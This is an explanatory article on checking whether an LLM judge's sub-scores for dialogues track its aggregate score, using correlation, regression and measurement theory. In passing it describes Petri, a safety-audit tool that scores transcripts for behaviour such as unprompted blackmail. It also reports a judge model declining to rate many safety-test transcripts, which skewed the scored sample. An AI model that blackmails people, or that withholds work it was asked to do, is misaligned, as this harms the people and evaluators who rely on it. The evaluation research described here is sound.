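# LLM-as-judge scoring of dialogue: checking whether sub-dimension scores track the aggregate score

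## How does a language model score a dialogue on several dimensions?

In LLM-as-a-judge evaluation, a large language model (LLM) grades a text by following written instructions. Researchers and companies use this method to grade conversations between people and chatbots, among other things. Human raters are slow and expensive, and older automatic metrics such as BLEU mostly count the words a reply shares with a reference answer. *Learning an Efficient Multi-Turn Dialogue Evaluator from Multiple Judges* (Tang, Feng et al., 2025) argues that such metrics miss much of what people notice in multi-turn conversations, and describes LLM judges as the mainstream approach.

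An LLM judge is a language model that grades dialogues using a rubric, a written set of criteria and a scale. Many rubrics have several dimensions, such as relevance or empathy, and the judge gives each one a sub-score. Most developers also want an aggregate score for the whole dialogue. The judge can assess the whole dialogue and report an overall score, or a program can calculate a composite score from the sub-scores with a fixed formula. In both cases the sub-scores should be consistent with the aggregate score, and some fairly simple statistics can test whether they are.

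### From a transcript to a row of numbers

One public example is a task on judging whole conversations from the twelfth Dialog System Technology Challenge (DSTC12), a research competition. *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the data and includes the prompt for the baseline judge, the simple system that the organizers supplied for comparison.

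The conversations came from undergraduate students. In the later rounds, each student received a random chatbot and topic, such as finding an apartment or asking for help with late homework, talked for roughly 15 turns, and then filled in a survey about the conversation. The organizers joined the transcripts to the survey answers and set aside 185 conversations for development and 120 for the final test.

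The baseline judge was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. Its prompt opens with a role (an impartial evaluator), lists the dimensions with a question for each, and closes with some rules. The judge must attend only to the chatbot's replies, give each relevant category a score from 1 to 5, add no commentary, and answer in JSON, a text format of labeled values that a program can read. The students answered questions under the same ten headings, though often in different words:

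| Dimension | What the judge has to assess | What the survey put to the students |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | Understanding and compassion for the user's situation or emotions | Whether the partner had genuine empathy |
| Trust | Whether the chatbot seems trustworthy | Whether the partner seems trustworthy |
| Skill | Competence in the subject, with accurate and relevant information | Whether the partner seems skilled |
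| Talent | Talent in the subject, with accurate and relevant information | Whether the partner seems talented |
| Capability | Whether the chatbot seems capable in dealing with the user | Whether the partner seems capable |
| Relevance | Whether all replies are relevant to what came before | Whether replies address the query with pertinent information |
| Non-repetition | Whether the chatbot avoids unnecessary repetition | How repetitive the chatbot was |
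| Proactivity | Whether the chatbot anticipates the user's needs | Whether replies move the conversation along different topics |
| Curiosity | Whether the chatbot explores the topic further | How much the chatbot tried to get to know the student |
| Overall | An overall assessment of the chatbot | How the conversation was |

For one conversation about apartments, the judge's answer might look like this (the numbers are invented): `{"Empathy": 3, "Trust": 4, "Skill": 4, "Talent": 4, "Capability": 4, "Relevance": 5, "Non-Repetition": 3, "Proactivity": 2, "Curiosity": 2, "Overall": 4}`. A short program parses the answer, copying the number after each label into the matching column of a table. The table has one row for each of the 120 test conversations.

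This rubric has faults that will affect the later results. Its definitions of skill and talent differ by only one word ("competence" versus "talent"), so giving both the same score is consistent with the instructions. The prompt lists non-repetition twice, and if the judge returns two values under the same label, Python's standard JSON parser keeps the second and drops the first without a warning. The scale doesn't describe what separates a 2 from a 4, although one competing team added such descriptions to its own prompt. A judge could also read "each relevant category" as permission to leave a dimension out.

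There is also more than one way to get a number out of the model. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and the probability of each token depends on everything before it. Jia, Komma and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging LLMs for Dialogue Quality Measurement*, describe two methods. The obvious one is to let the model write its answer and read the rating from the text. The other is to look at the probabilities that the model gives to the possible ratings and take their weighted average:

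rating = Σ rᵢ × wᵢ, where wᵢ = pᵢ / Σ pⱼ

Here rᵢ is a possible rating and pᵢ is its probability. If the leading candidates are 4 with probability 0.6 and 5 with probability 0.3, their normalized weights are two thirds and one third, and the rating is 4.33. The model's written answer would most often be 4. The difference matters for the statistics because whole-number ratings on a five-point scale produce many ties.

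Jia and colleagues also found that judges were more accurate when they analyzed the dialogue before labeling it. Tang and colleagues' template uses this order. Each of their five judges writes an explanation, then compares two dialogues on ten dimensions and overall, choosing "A", "B" or "Fair". The DSTC12 baseline bans commentary, so there is no written reasoning to inspect.

A judge's response sometimes lacks a score for a required dimension. Apple's programming framework for evaluations has a named error for this, *ModelJudgeError.missingDimension(_:response:)*. Judges can also refuse to score a dialogue at all. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5, acting as a judge of safety-test transcripts, declined to rate 126 of 893, while GPT-5.6 Sol declined 9. The researchers averaged the two judges' scores when both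 were available, used the single score when only one judge had answered, and dropped the transcripts with no score. Most of the transcripts that Opus 5 declined concerned cyberattacks or weapons, such as chemical and biological ones, so a correlation calculated from its scores alone would describe a milder set of conversations than the researchers collected.

### One call or several

The DSTC12 baseline uses single-call scoring, in which the judge gives all its scores in one response. Each token depends on the ones before it, and the overall score comes last, so the sub-scores can influence it. The judge could produce a sensible overall score by roughly averaging the sub-scores, without going back to the conversation. In separate-call scoring, the judge gives each score in its own response, so it can't average scores it has already written. But the same model still reads the same transcript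 each time, so whether the scores are more independent needs testing.

*ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) scores each aspect of a dialogue in a separate call to the judge model. It is a benchmark of 2,620 problems in which an AI agent helps a simulated user by calling online services, or "tools". The user starts with a vague request, answers the agent's questions, and then makes two follow-up requests. The judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, grades each finished dialogue on five aspects, giving each a score of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Ordinary code then multiplies each score by a published weight and adds the results, so the aggregate is a composite score and no model judges the dialogue as a whole.

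The table shows the weights and two agents' scores on the same problem. The user wanted to know about the Samsung Galaxy S23, but the tool's list of phone brands was cut off at Lenovo.

| Aspect | Weight | What the judge's prompt covers | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.30 | Accurate use of what the tools returned | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Consistency | 0.20 | No contradictions between earlier and later statements | 1.00 | 1.00 |
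| Relevance | 0.20 | Suitable choice of tools for the request | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Efficiency | 0.20 | Few and well-ordered tool calls | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Adaptability | 0.10 | Good reactions to failures and unclear requests | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Composite | 1.00 | | 0.925 | 0.600 |

Opus 4.8's composite score is the weighted sum 0.30 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 1.00 + 0.20 × 0.25 + 0.20 × 0.50 + 0.10 × 1.00 = 0.600. A one-level change in correctness moves the composite by 0.075, compared with 0.025 for adaptability.

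The five prompts are far more detailed than the one-line questions of DSTC12. Each has a definition, a list of things the judge must ignore because they belong to the other four aspects, steps to follow, and a description of every score level. For relevance, the judge must classify each tool call as appropriate, questionable or unnecessary before scoring. Four of the five prompts tell the judge to pick the lower score when in doubt.

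Detailed scoring rules can also push two sub-scores in opposite directions. The efficiency prompt prescribes a score of 1.0 for an agent that never uses a tool, even if it should have used one, while the relevance prompt prescribes 0.0 for failing to use a tool the task called for. If the judge finds no fault on the other three aspects, the composite for such a dialogue is still 0.80. A correlation between efficiency and relevance scores would therefore partly reflect how the rules were written.

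The scoring prompt is a better guide to what a sub-score measures than the column name or the definition in the paper's main text. Gholami and colleagues define relevance in the main text as whether the assistant's turns address the user's request, but the prompt that produced the scores is about the choice of tools and their settings. An agent could choose its tools well and still give an answer that misses the point, and the relevance score would not reflect that.

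### One reply or the whole dialogue

Both rubrics above work at the dialogue level, where the judge reads the entire conversation and gives each dimension a single score. In turn-level scoring, the judge grades one reply at a time, taking the earlier conversation into account. According to Mendonça and colleagues, earlier competitions had concentrated on turns. A single reply can be relevant, but some qualities, such as repetitiveness, hardly exist except across several replies. ToolTurns also scores individual requests, a level between the turn and the whole dialogue. A second judge decides separately for each of the three requests whether the agent met the user's need, and the share of successes becomes the dialogue's task-success score.

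Whether a judge scores single turns or whole dialogues affects what the score can detect. Gholami and colleagues tested a program that checks a simulated user's messages and rewrites poor ones. It rewrote 536 of 1,272 messages. Automatic rules found 41.2% fewer defects in the rewritten messages than in the originals, and a human annotator preferred the new version in 63.3% of 120 blind comparisons. But when an LLM judge graded whole dialogues, the weighted scores were 0.871 with the program and 0.862 without it. Gholami and colleagues do not treat that gap as evidence, because the unchanged messages in each dialogue dilute the effect of the rewriting. Similar dialogue-level scores may therefore hide a real change in single turns.

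### Why developers want a profile and one number

A set of sub-scores, or profile, helps with diagnosis. *Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026) splits each task of its Chinese dialogue benchmark into small items that a response either satisfies or misses, to locate the requirement that failed. It also ranks 22 model configurations by a weighted total. GPT-5.5 came first overall, but no model was best in all six abilities the benchmark covers, so a developer who cares mainly about one of them might reasonably choose another model.

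Safety testing has the same two needs. Petri is an open-source tool in which an "auditor" model draws a "target" model into a long conversation, and a judge then looks for bad behavior in the transcript. Anthropic, which released Petri in October 2025, has used it in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The current documentation, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, lists 38 built-in dimensions, each scored from 1 to 10. Earlier documentation, Safety Research's *Scorer*, lists narrow dimensions such as unprompted blackmail alongside very broad ones such as "concerning" and "needs attention". Any transcript containing blackmail should score high on all three, so some overlap is built into the list.

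A few of Petri's dimensions measure the quality of the test itself, such as whether the auditor failed to set up a coherent scenario. Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* advises users to look at these first, since the target's scores from a failed audit are mostly noise. It also warns that a high score is bad on most dimensions but good on "admirable". Researchers should therefore expect a negative correlation between "admirable" and "concerning".

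Researchers can use dozens of scores per transcript to find the conversations most worth reading, which is one use Anthropic gives for them. But people deciding on a release want a shorter summary. Anthropic's account of Claude Mythos 5.1 sums up an automated behavioral audit with one headline result, a slight regression on "overall misaligned behavior".

A developer might choose between two versions of a chatbot by the overall score and then read the sub-scores to decide what to fix. If the overall score depends on something outside the rubric, such as the length of the replies, the developer can spend months improving the weakest dimension without changing the score that decides the release. If every sub-score instead repeats the judge's general impression, all nine give the same information and don't help the developer decide what to fix.

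### Correlation, regression and R²

Correlation is usually the first check of whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. For example, a judge might give five dialogues relevance scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and overall scores of 2, 2, 3, 5 and 5.

| Dialogue | Relevance | Overall | Overall according to the line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1.6 | +0.4 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
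| C | 3 | 3 | 3.4 | −0.4 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 4.3 | +0.7 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 5.2 | −0.2 |

Pearson's correlation, written r, measures how closely the points follow a straight line. It runs from −1 (a perfect falling line) through 0 (no linear relation) to +1 (a perfect rising line). The calculation uses each score's deviation from its average, which is 3 for relevance and 3.4 for overall. Multiplying the two deviations for each dialogue and adding the five products gives 9.0. Dividing this by the square root of the product of the two sums of squared deviations, √(10 × 9.2) = 9.59, gives r = 0.94.

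Correlation doesn't measure differences in level between two scores. If the overall score were always exactly one point below the relevance score, r would be 1 even though the two scores were never equal.

Spearman's correlation, written ρ (rho), applies the same calculation to ranks. Tied dialogues share the average of their places, so the overall scores 2, 2, 3, 5, 5 become the ranks 1.5, 1.5, 3, 4.5, 4.5. Here ρ is 0.95. Researchers often prefer Spearman's correlation for judges' scores because it uses only their order, and the step from 1 to 2 may not mean as much as the step from 4 to 5.

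Regression finds the formula that best predicts one score from another. The usual method, least squares, picks the line with the smallest sum of squared differences between the actual and predicted scores. For the five dialogues, that line is overall = 0.7 + 0.9 × relevance, so each extra point of relevance goes with a predicted overall score 0.9 points higher. With several sub-scores, the method gives each one its own weight.

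R² is the share of the variation in one score that the fitted formula accounts for. The squared deviations of the overall scores from their average add up to 9.2. The squared differences from the fitted line, in the last column, add up to 1.10. So R² = 1 − 1.10/9.2 = 0.88, and 12% of the variation remains unexplained. With a single predictor, R² is the square of r.

Five dialogues are far too few to draw a conclusion about a real judge, and the line predicts an impossible score of 5.2 for dialogue E. A high R² also doesn't show why the two scores are related. The judge may have based its overall score on relevance, or a third feature of the dialogues, such as fluent writing, may have raised both.

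### Internal and external checks

Reliability and validity are two further ideas from the theory of testing people. Reliability is how far a score repeats when the same thing is scored again. Judges are not perfectly repeatable, partly because the software usually adds some randomness to the choice of each token. A setting called temperature controls how much. Gholami and colleagues ran their judge at 0.2, and Jia and colleagues ran theirs at 0.7. Validity is how far the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of what it is named for. A score can be reliable without being valid. For example, a judge that follows the ToolTurns rule for efficiency will give 1.0 every time to an agent that wrongly used no tools, which is perfectly reliable but a poor measure of what most people would call efficiency.

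Comparing a judge's scores with each other, as in the example of relevance and overall, is an internal check. It needs only the scores, not human labels. An external check compares the scores with something outside the judge, such as human ratings or the outcome of a task. DSTC12 ranked its entrants by an external check, Spearman's correlation with the students' survey answers. The correlations were low on most dimensions. For repetition, the judge scored whether the chatbot avoided it, while the students rated how repetitive the chatbot was, so one of the two scales has to be reversed before interpreting the correlation. A simpler external check, which Safety Research recommends for any new Petri dimension, is to read a sample of transcripts and see whether the scores look right.

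In ToolTurns, the composite is calculated from five sub-scores, so regressing it on all five would give an R² of 1, apart from rounding. But across nine agents, the rankings by average composite and by task success rate correlated at only ρ = 0.23. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest average composite, 0.817, and the second-lowest success rate, 56.3%. An LLM judge decided task success, and it agreed fairly well with human annotators (Cohen's κ, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.68). On the Samsung problem, GPT-5.4-mini had a composite of 0.925 but gave up on all three requests. Opus 4.8 had a composite of 0.600, but it told the user that the database was unreliable, described the phone from its own knowledge, and passed all three.

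## Is the aggregate calculated from the sub-scores or judged separately?

A correlation between relevance and the aggregate score means one thing in ToolTurns, where the composite contains the relevance score, and another in DSTC12, where the judge gives an overall score of its own. Researchers who compare sub-scores with an aggregate are usually in one of four situations:

| Where the aggregate comes from | What a close fit shows | What a poor fit may mean |
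|---|---|---|
| A formula applied to the sub-scores | The software read and combined the scores correctly | A software error, or a formula that isn't a weighted sum |
| The judge, in the same response as the sub-scores | The response is consistent with itself | The judge used something outside the rubric, or scored carelessly |
| The judge, in a separate response | The judge's general opinion matches its detailed ones | Missing dimensions, a vague idea of "overall", or random variation between responses |
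| People | The sub-scores capture something people care about | Missing dimensions, poor judging, or disagreement among the people |

### What each comparison tests

Regressing the ToolTurns composite on its five sub-scores would give an R² of 1 even if the judge had picked every score at random, because the composite is calculated from them. The regression tests only the parsing and arithmetic, but it is worth running once because it could reveal a program that swaps two columns or counts a missing score as zero in the total.

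The published ToolTurns results allow a rough version of this test. The weighted sum of an agent's five average sub-scores should equal its average composite, because the order of averaging and adding makes no difference. For eight of the nine agents, the two numbers match to within 0.001. For GPT-4o-mini, the weighted sum is 0.644 and the published composite is 0.646, a larger gap than rounding can explain. Missing scores are a likely cause, because Gholami and colleagues leave out dialogues for which the judge returned an error. If errors are more common for some aspects than others, the five averages cover slightly different dialogues.

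When the judge gives its sub-scores and overall score in the same response, a close fit between them is weak evidence, because the judge may have averaged the sub-scores. A poor fit is more informative. If a judge gives a chatbot 4s and 5s on every dimension and then a 2 overall, something outside the rubric probably affected the overall score. The order of the questions may also matter, because a judge asked for the overall score first can fit the sub-scores to it. A researcher could run both orders and compare the results.

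Asking for the overall score in a separate response removes that shortcut, and the score can then differ from one calculated from the sub-scores. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Transforming User-Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators with an Integrated LLM-AHP System*, tested this on short written texts rather than dialogues. A small open model, Qwen3-1.7B, scored Amazon software reviews on four criteria (clear sentiment, expertise, specific detail and internal consistency), and a program added a score for word count. They compared weighted composites of these five scores with a baseline, a single overall score from the model. The overall score had a Spearman correlation of −0.11 with the number of readers who had voted a review helpful, while the best composite reached 0.43. But when the task was to recognize depressive tweets, both kinds of score were right about 77% of the time. Word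 count probably explains much of the gap on the reviews, since it had the largest weight in the composite and was not a component of the overall score.

Human verdicts are the hardest to interpret. When Bang and colleagues used ordinary regression to predict the votes, word count received 79% of the total weight, while expertise and specificity had small negative weights. Taken literally, readers find expert reviews slightly less helpful than other reviews of the same length. Bang and colleagues attribute this to the judge's scores, which tend to bunch in the middle of the scale and so give the regression little variation to use. Another possibility is that long reviews contain more detail, so the regression attributed the effect of specificity to word count. A poor fit or an odd weight can come from the rubric, the judge or the people, and the regression doesn't show which.

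### Why every part correlates with its total

Researchers often correlate each sub-score with the composite. These correlations are too high, because each sub-score is part of the composite and correlates perfectly with itself. *Part-whole inflation*, from the documentation of the test-analysis program Lertap 5, describes the same problem for exam questions and total marks.

The size of the effect is easy to derive in a simple case. Suppose there are k sub-scores, each with a variance of 1, and every pair has the same correlation ρ. The sum of the sub-scores can stand in for their mean, since dividing by k doesn't change a correlation. The covariance of one sub-score with the sum is 1 (from itself) plus ρ for each of the other k − 1 sub-scores:

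covariance = 1 + (k − 1)ρ

The variance of the sum is k times this amount. Dividing the covariance by the square root of that variance gives the correlation:

r = √((1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k)

When four sub-scores are unrelated, each correlates √(1/4) = 0.5 with their mean. A developer who sees four correlations of 0.5 might conclude that the rubric is fairly coherent, even though its four dimensions are unrelated.

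Correlating each sub-score with the mean of the others fixes this problem. In the same simple case, that correlation is ρ√((k − 1) / (1 + (k − 2)ρ)), which is zero when the sub-scores are uncorrelated.

| Sub-scores | Correlation between each pair | Correlation with the mean of all | Correlation with the mean of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
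| 5 | 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

According to Lertap 5, the inflation is minimal when a test has many items but can be noticeable with about 30 or fewer, as in most dialogue rubrics. The blog post *Subscale/total correlations* (2021) points out that psychology researchers usually make this correction for single questions but, oddly, report the raw correlation when they compare a whole subscale with the total. The sub-scores of a dialogue rubric need the correction just as much.

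An overall score given directly by a judge or a person isn't a sum of the sub-scores, so it doesn't need correcting. But if a judge averages its own sub-scores in a single response, this inflates the correlation between each sub-score and the overall score just as a formula would. With nine unrelated sub-scores of equal spread, averaging alone would produce a correlation of about 0.33.

### Nominal and effective weights

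The weights in a composite set how much gain in one sub-score offsets a loss in another, which is not strictly the same as how important each sub-score is. ToolTurns weights correctness at 0.30 and adaptability at 0.10, so an agent that drops one level in correctness can make up the loss by gaining three levels in adaptability. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to building indices such as country rankings, likewise describes the weights in a sum as trade-offs.

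A sub-score's influence on the ranking of dialogues also depends on how much it varies. Suppose a composite is the plain average of relevance and safety scores, and the two are uncorrelated. Relevance scores have a standard deviation of 1.0, but safety scores have one of only 0.2 because nearly every dialogue gets a 5. Relevance then contributes 0.5² × 1.0² = 0.25 to the composite's variance, and safety contributes 0.5² × 0.2² = 0.01. Although the formula weights them equally, relevance accounts for 96% of the variance and safety for 4%, so the composite ranks dialogues almost as relevance alone would.

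The effective weight of a sub-score is its share of the composite's variance once correlations are taken into account:

effective weight = covariance(wᵢxᵢ, y) / variance(y)

Here wᵢ is the nominal weight, xᵢ the sub-score and y the composite. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, trace this measure to psychological testing in the late 1960s. Effective weights always add up to 100%, but an individual weight can be negative. This is one reason Paruolo and colleagues prefer to measure how much the variance of the composite would fall, on average, if one sub-score were held fixed.

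The formula for effective weights, applied to the nine agents' average scores in ToolTurns, gives these results:

| Aspect | Nominal weight | Lowest and highest agent average | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 30% | 0.708–0.866 | 29.1% |
| Consistency | 20% | 0.836–0.924 | 9.7% |
| Relevance | 20% | 0.581–0.788 | 19.5% |
| Efficiency | 20% | 0.433–0.696 | 27.6% |
| Adaptability | 10% | 0.569–0.908 | 14.1% |

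Efficiency and consistency have the same nominal weight, but efficiency accounts for nearly three times as much of the difference between agents because it varies widely among the nine, while all of them are fairly consistent. Gholami and colleagues call efficiency the largest single source of differences in the composite, though correctness accounts for slightly more by this measure. Efficiency's large influence helps explain why GPT-5.4-mini came first on the composite despite its poor success rate. It made the fewest tool calls of any agent, and its efficiency score alone puts it 0.018 ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, more than its overall lead of 0.008.

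These figures describe nine averages, and the effective weights across individual dialogues could be quite different. An effective weight depends on which dialogues are scored. In the example of relevance and safety, conversations designed to provoke unsafe replies would spread out the safety scores and give them much more influence on the aggregate.

Correlations between sub-scores change the effective weights too. Suppose a developer averages the nine DSTC12 sub-scores, which all have the same spread. If skill, talent and capability always receive identical scores, and the other six are uncorrelated with them and with each other, those three dimensions account for 60% of the composite's variance despite having a third of the nominal weight. The OECD calls this double counting, but warns against automatically cutting the weights of correlated measures. For example, the share of firms that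 use the internet and the share that have a website had a correlation of 0.88, but may still describe different aspects of technology use.

When components are very strongly correlated, their nominal weights stop mattering. Paruolo and colleagues examined the United Nations' 2009 Human Development Index, which combined life expectancy, literacy, school enrollment and income with weights from 11% to 33%. The four measures were so strongly correlated that fixing any one of them would have removed roughly 80% of the index's variance. Paruolo and colleagues call weights in such cases "little more than cosmetic". Negative correlations can instead give equally weighted components very different influence. In an index of sustainable societies, fixing one of two equally weighted components would have removed about two thirds of the variance, while fixing the other would have removed less than a tenth.

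Adjusting the weights doesn't always give each component its intended importance. Paruolo and colleagues tried to find weights that would do this for five indices, but for four of them there was no solution without negative weights. Similarly, if a judge's sub-scores are highly correlated, raising the weight on empathy from 15% to 25% might not change how the chatbots rank.

### Ingredients of quality or symptoms of it

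Whether the sub-scores should correlate with each other depends on how the dimensions relate to quality. *The Fallacy of Formative Measurement* (Edwards, 2011) compares measurement theory's two main models of that relationship.

In reflective measurement, the scores are symptoms of one underlying trait:

xᵢ = λᵢξ + δᵢ

Here ξ is the trait, λᵢ is how strongly a score responds to it, and δᵢ is everything else that affects that score. Edwards's example is autonomy at work, measured by agreement with statements such as "Making my own decisions". People with more autonomy should agree more with all such statements, so the answers should correlate. If the trait and the scores have a variance of 1, two scores with λ = 0.8 should have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Leaving out one statement makes the measurement less reliable but doesn't change which trait it measures.

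In formative measurement, the scores are ingredients:

η = γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + … + ζ

Here η is the quality that the ingredients make up, each γ is the effect of one ingredient, and ζ is whatever the list leaves out. Overall job satisfaction, for example, is made up of satisfaction with pay, coworkers, promotion and so on. Good pay doesn't make coworkers pleasant, so these scores need not correlate. Leaving out pay would change the meaning of the total.

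*Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research* (Kruasom, 2026) distinguishes this second model from a pure composite, which has no ζ because a rule fixes the total exactly. The ToolTurns aggregate is a pure composite. An overall score given by a judge or a person can include ζ, the parts of quality that the rubric misses.

Both models can describe the DSTC12 rubric. If chatbots differ mainly in general ability, an abler one is more relevant, more empathetic and less repetitive, and the sub-scores are symptoms of that ability. If a good conversation needs empathy, relevance and variety, and a chatbot can have any of these without the others, the sub-scores are ingredients of quality. The rubric looks like a mixture, with skill, talent and capability as three attempts to measure one trait and non-repetition as a separate ingredient. The ToolTurns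 prompts fit the ingredient model better because they tell the judge to ignore matters that belong to other aspects.

If the dimensions are symptoms of one underlying quality, "tracking" should mean that every sub-score rises and falls with the others. The right statistic is the correlation between each sub-score and the mean of the others. A low correlation is a reason to rewrite or drop the dimension, and the guidelines in *Psychological, psychiatric, and behavioral sciences measurement scales* (2025) suggest considering removal when it is below 0.30.

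The same rule works badly for ingredients. If non-repetition is unrelated to empathy or relevance, it will fall below 0.30, and a developer who drops it will have a composite that no longer penalizes repetition. Kruasom argues that agreement between formative scores isn't a test of their validity. It is more useful to check whether the list covers the important parts of quality, whether two entries overlap too much, and how the scores relate to outside measures. For ingredients, "tracking" should mean that the overall score rises when one sub-score rises and the others stay the same.

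A composite can't test this, because its formula guarantees the result. Edwards says a formative model with a ζ needs at least two general measures besides the ingredients, such as ratings of the statement "overall, this employee performs the job well". Rhemtulla, van Bork and Borsboom (2015) agree that ingredients alone can't establish what a set of scores measures. For a chatbot, the general measures could be the students' rating of the whole conversation and a question about whether they would use the chatbot again. But the answer depends on the choice of outcome, since weights fitted to users' enjoyment may favor empathy and weights fitted to completed tasks may favor correctness.

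Correlations alone can't show which model is right. Edwards and Bagozzi (2000), in *On the Nature and Direction of Relationships Between Constructs and Measures*, point out that poorly made symptoms may correlate weakly and that ingredients may happen to correlate strongly. With an LLM judge, strong correlations may also arise because a general impression affects every score. Edwards and Bagozzi suggest also imagining that the trait changes and asking whether the score would change as a result. If a chatbot became better in general, its relevance score would probably rise. It is much less clear that its curiosity score would, since a good train-booking assistant has little reason to ask about the user's hobbies.

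Edwards rejects formative measurement, arguing that a total made from distinct things has no clear meaning, much like a survey question that asks about three things at once. A chatbot with scores of 5, 3 and 1 has the same average as one with 3, 3 and 3, but a developer would fix them differently. Bollen and Diamantopoulos (2017) defend formative measurement in *In Defense of Causal-Formative Indicators*, which they call a minority report. *The Puzzling Unidimensionality of DSM-5 Substance Use Disorder Diagnoses* describes formative models as "measurement by fiat", in which an authority decides what counts, as in professional accreditation. That seems a fair description of most dialogue composites. A company is entitled to decide what it wants from its chatbot, but it should present the composite as a summary of its own priorities and report the sub-scores alongside it.

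## How are correlation and regression used as a check?

The check starts from a table with one row per dialogue and one column per score. A researcher plots each sub-score against the aggregate, calculates the correlations, and uses regression to predict the aggregate from all the sub-scores at once. The researcher then inspects the regression's weights and errors, tests it on new dialogues, and estimates how much each result would change with a different sample. Regression is most useful when a judge or a person gives the overall score directly, because if the score is calculated from the sub-scores, regression only recovers the formula.

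### Plotting the scores

When both scores use a five-point scale, a scatter plot of 120 dialogues shows at most 25 distinct dots, because dialogues with the same pair of scores overlap. Researchers can shift each dot slightly at random or use a grid showing the number of dialogues with each pair of scores.

The plot comes first because very different patterns can produce the same correlation. Suppose a judge scores 100 dialogues, and a software fault cut four of them off after one turn:

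| | Overall 1 | Overall 4 | Overall 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Relevance 4 | 0 | 24 | 24 |
| Relevance 5 | 0 | 24 | 24 |

Pearson's correlation between relevance and the overall score is 0.66 across all 100 conversations but exactly zero among the 96 that worked. The 0.66 therefore depends on the four failures, though many developers would conclude from it that relevance tracks the overall score fairly well. Spearman's correlation for all 100 is only 0.15, because ranking limits how far the four failures can be from the rest.

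### Choosing a correlation

Judges' scores contain many ties. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, had three judges score 15,406 answers to single prompts in several formats. On a scale from 1 to 5, two randomly chosen answers had the same score 24–30% of the time. On a scale from 0 to 100, this fell only to 10–14%, because the judges mostly used multiples of five.

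Kendall's correlation, τ (tau), makes the treatment of ties explicit. It looks at every pair of dialogues and counts the pairs that both scores put in the same order (C) and the pairs that they put in opposite orders (D). Its two common versions differ in what they divide by:

τ_a = (C − D) / all pairs

τ_b = (C − D) / √(pairs untied on one score × pairs untied on the other)

The five dialogues in the earlier example have relevance scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and overall scores of 2, 2, 3, 5 and 5. Of their ten pairs, eight are in the same order on both scores and two tie on the overall score, so τ_a is 0.80 and τ_b is 8/√(10 × 8) = 0.89.

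Whether Kendall's τ_a or τ_b is better depends on what the scores are for. Gondara and colleagues wanted to pick the best answer to each prompt, which means picking at random when answers tie for first place. A simple accept-or-reject format had the highest τ_b for two of the three judges, even though it left the top score tied on 77–78% of prompts. They recommend τ_a for this purpose.

In a rubric check, a tie may be correct, since two dialogues can be equally good. τ_b is then reasonable if all the scores have the same number of levels. So is Spearman's correlation with the usual correction for ties, which *Play Favorites* (2025) uses to compare judges with human annotators. With very few levels, even rank correlations are hard to use. *Eye of Judgement* (2025), which evaluates Russian-language models mostly on a scale of 0, 1 and 2, cites ties as a reason for not calculating Spearman's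 correlation for individual criteria. Pearson's correlation is also worth reporting, because ordinary regression is based on it.

Correlation is undefined for a score that never varies. If a judge gives every dialogue a 5 for safety, the formula divides by zero, and researchers often leave the missing result out of any average. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) shows how this omission can mislead when researchers compare automatic translation scores with human ones. Rounding one metric's scores into a few broad bands greatly raised its average correlation, because the scores within difficult groups of translations all became tied and those groups dropped out of the average. A constant sub-score should therefore stay in the results, labeled as constant.

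### What a regression weight adds

Regressing the overall score on two sub-scores together can show whether they carry the same information, which correlating each with the overall score separately can't. The researcher standardizes every score by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. A regression weight of 0.5 for a sub-score then means that a rise of one standard deviation in that sub-score goes with a rise of half a standard deviation in the overall score, if the other sub-score stays the same.

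Suppose relevance has a correlation of 0.8 with the overall score, empathy has one of 0.6, and the two sub-scores correlate 0.6 with each other. Least squares picks weights that leave the errors uncorrelated with both sub-scores, which gives two equations:

0.80 = b₁ + 0.60 × b₂

0.60 = 0.60 × b₁ + b₂

Each correlation is the sub-score's own weight plus whatever it borrows from the other one through their overlap. The solution is:

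b₁ (relevance) = (0.80 − 0.60 × 0.60) / (1 − 0.60²) = 0.6875

b₂ (empathy) = (0.60 − 0.60 × 0.80) / (1 − 0.60²) = 0.1875

R² is the sum of each sub-score's weight times its correlation with the overall score, which here is 0.6875 × 0.80 + 0.1875 × 0.60 = 0.66. Relevance alone would give 0.80² = 0.64, so empathy adds only 0.02. About 0.41 of empathy's 0.60 correlation comes through its overlap with relevance. A sub-score can correlate well with the overall score but add little to the prediction.

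*Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022) used this approach on real dialogues, though with human raters. Students held 400 conversations of about 30 turns with four chatbots and rated the quality of each conversation from 1 to 5. Paid annotators who had not taken part then rated the same conversations on several dimensions, so that one person's general impression could not shape both sets of ratings. Finch and colleagues first predicted quality from one dimension at a time. They then put all the dimensions into one regression and removed them one by one, each time choosing the dimension whose removal reduced the fit least.

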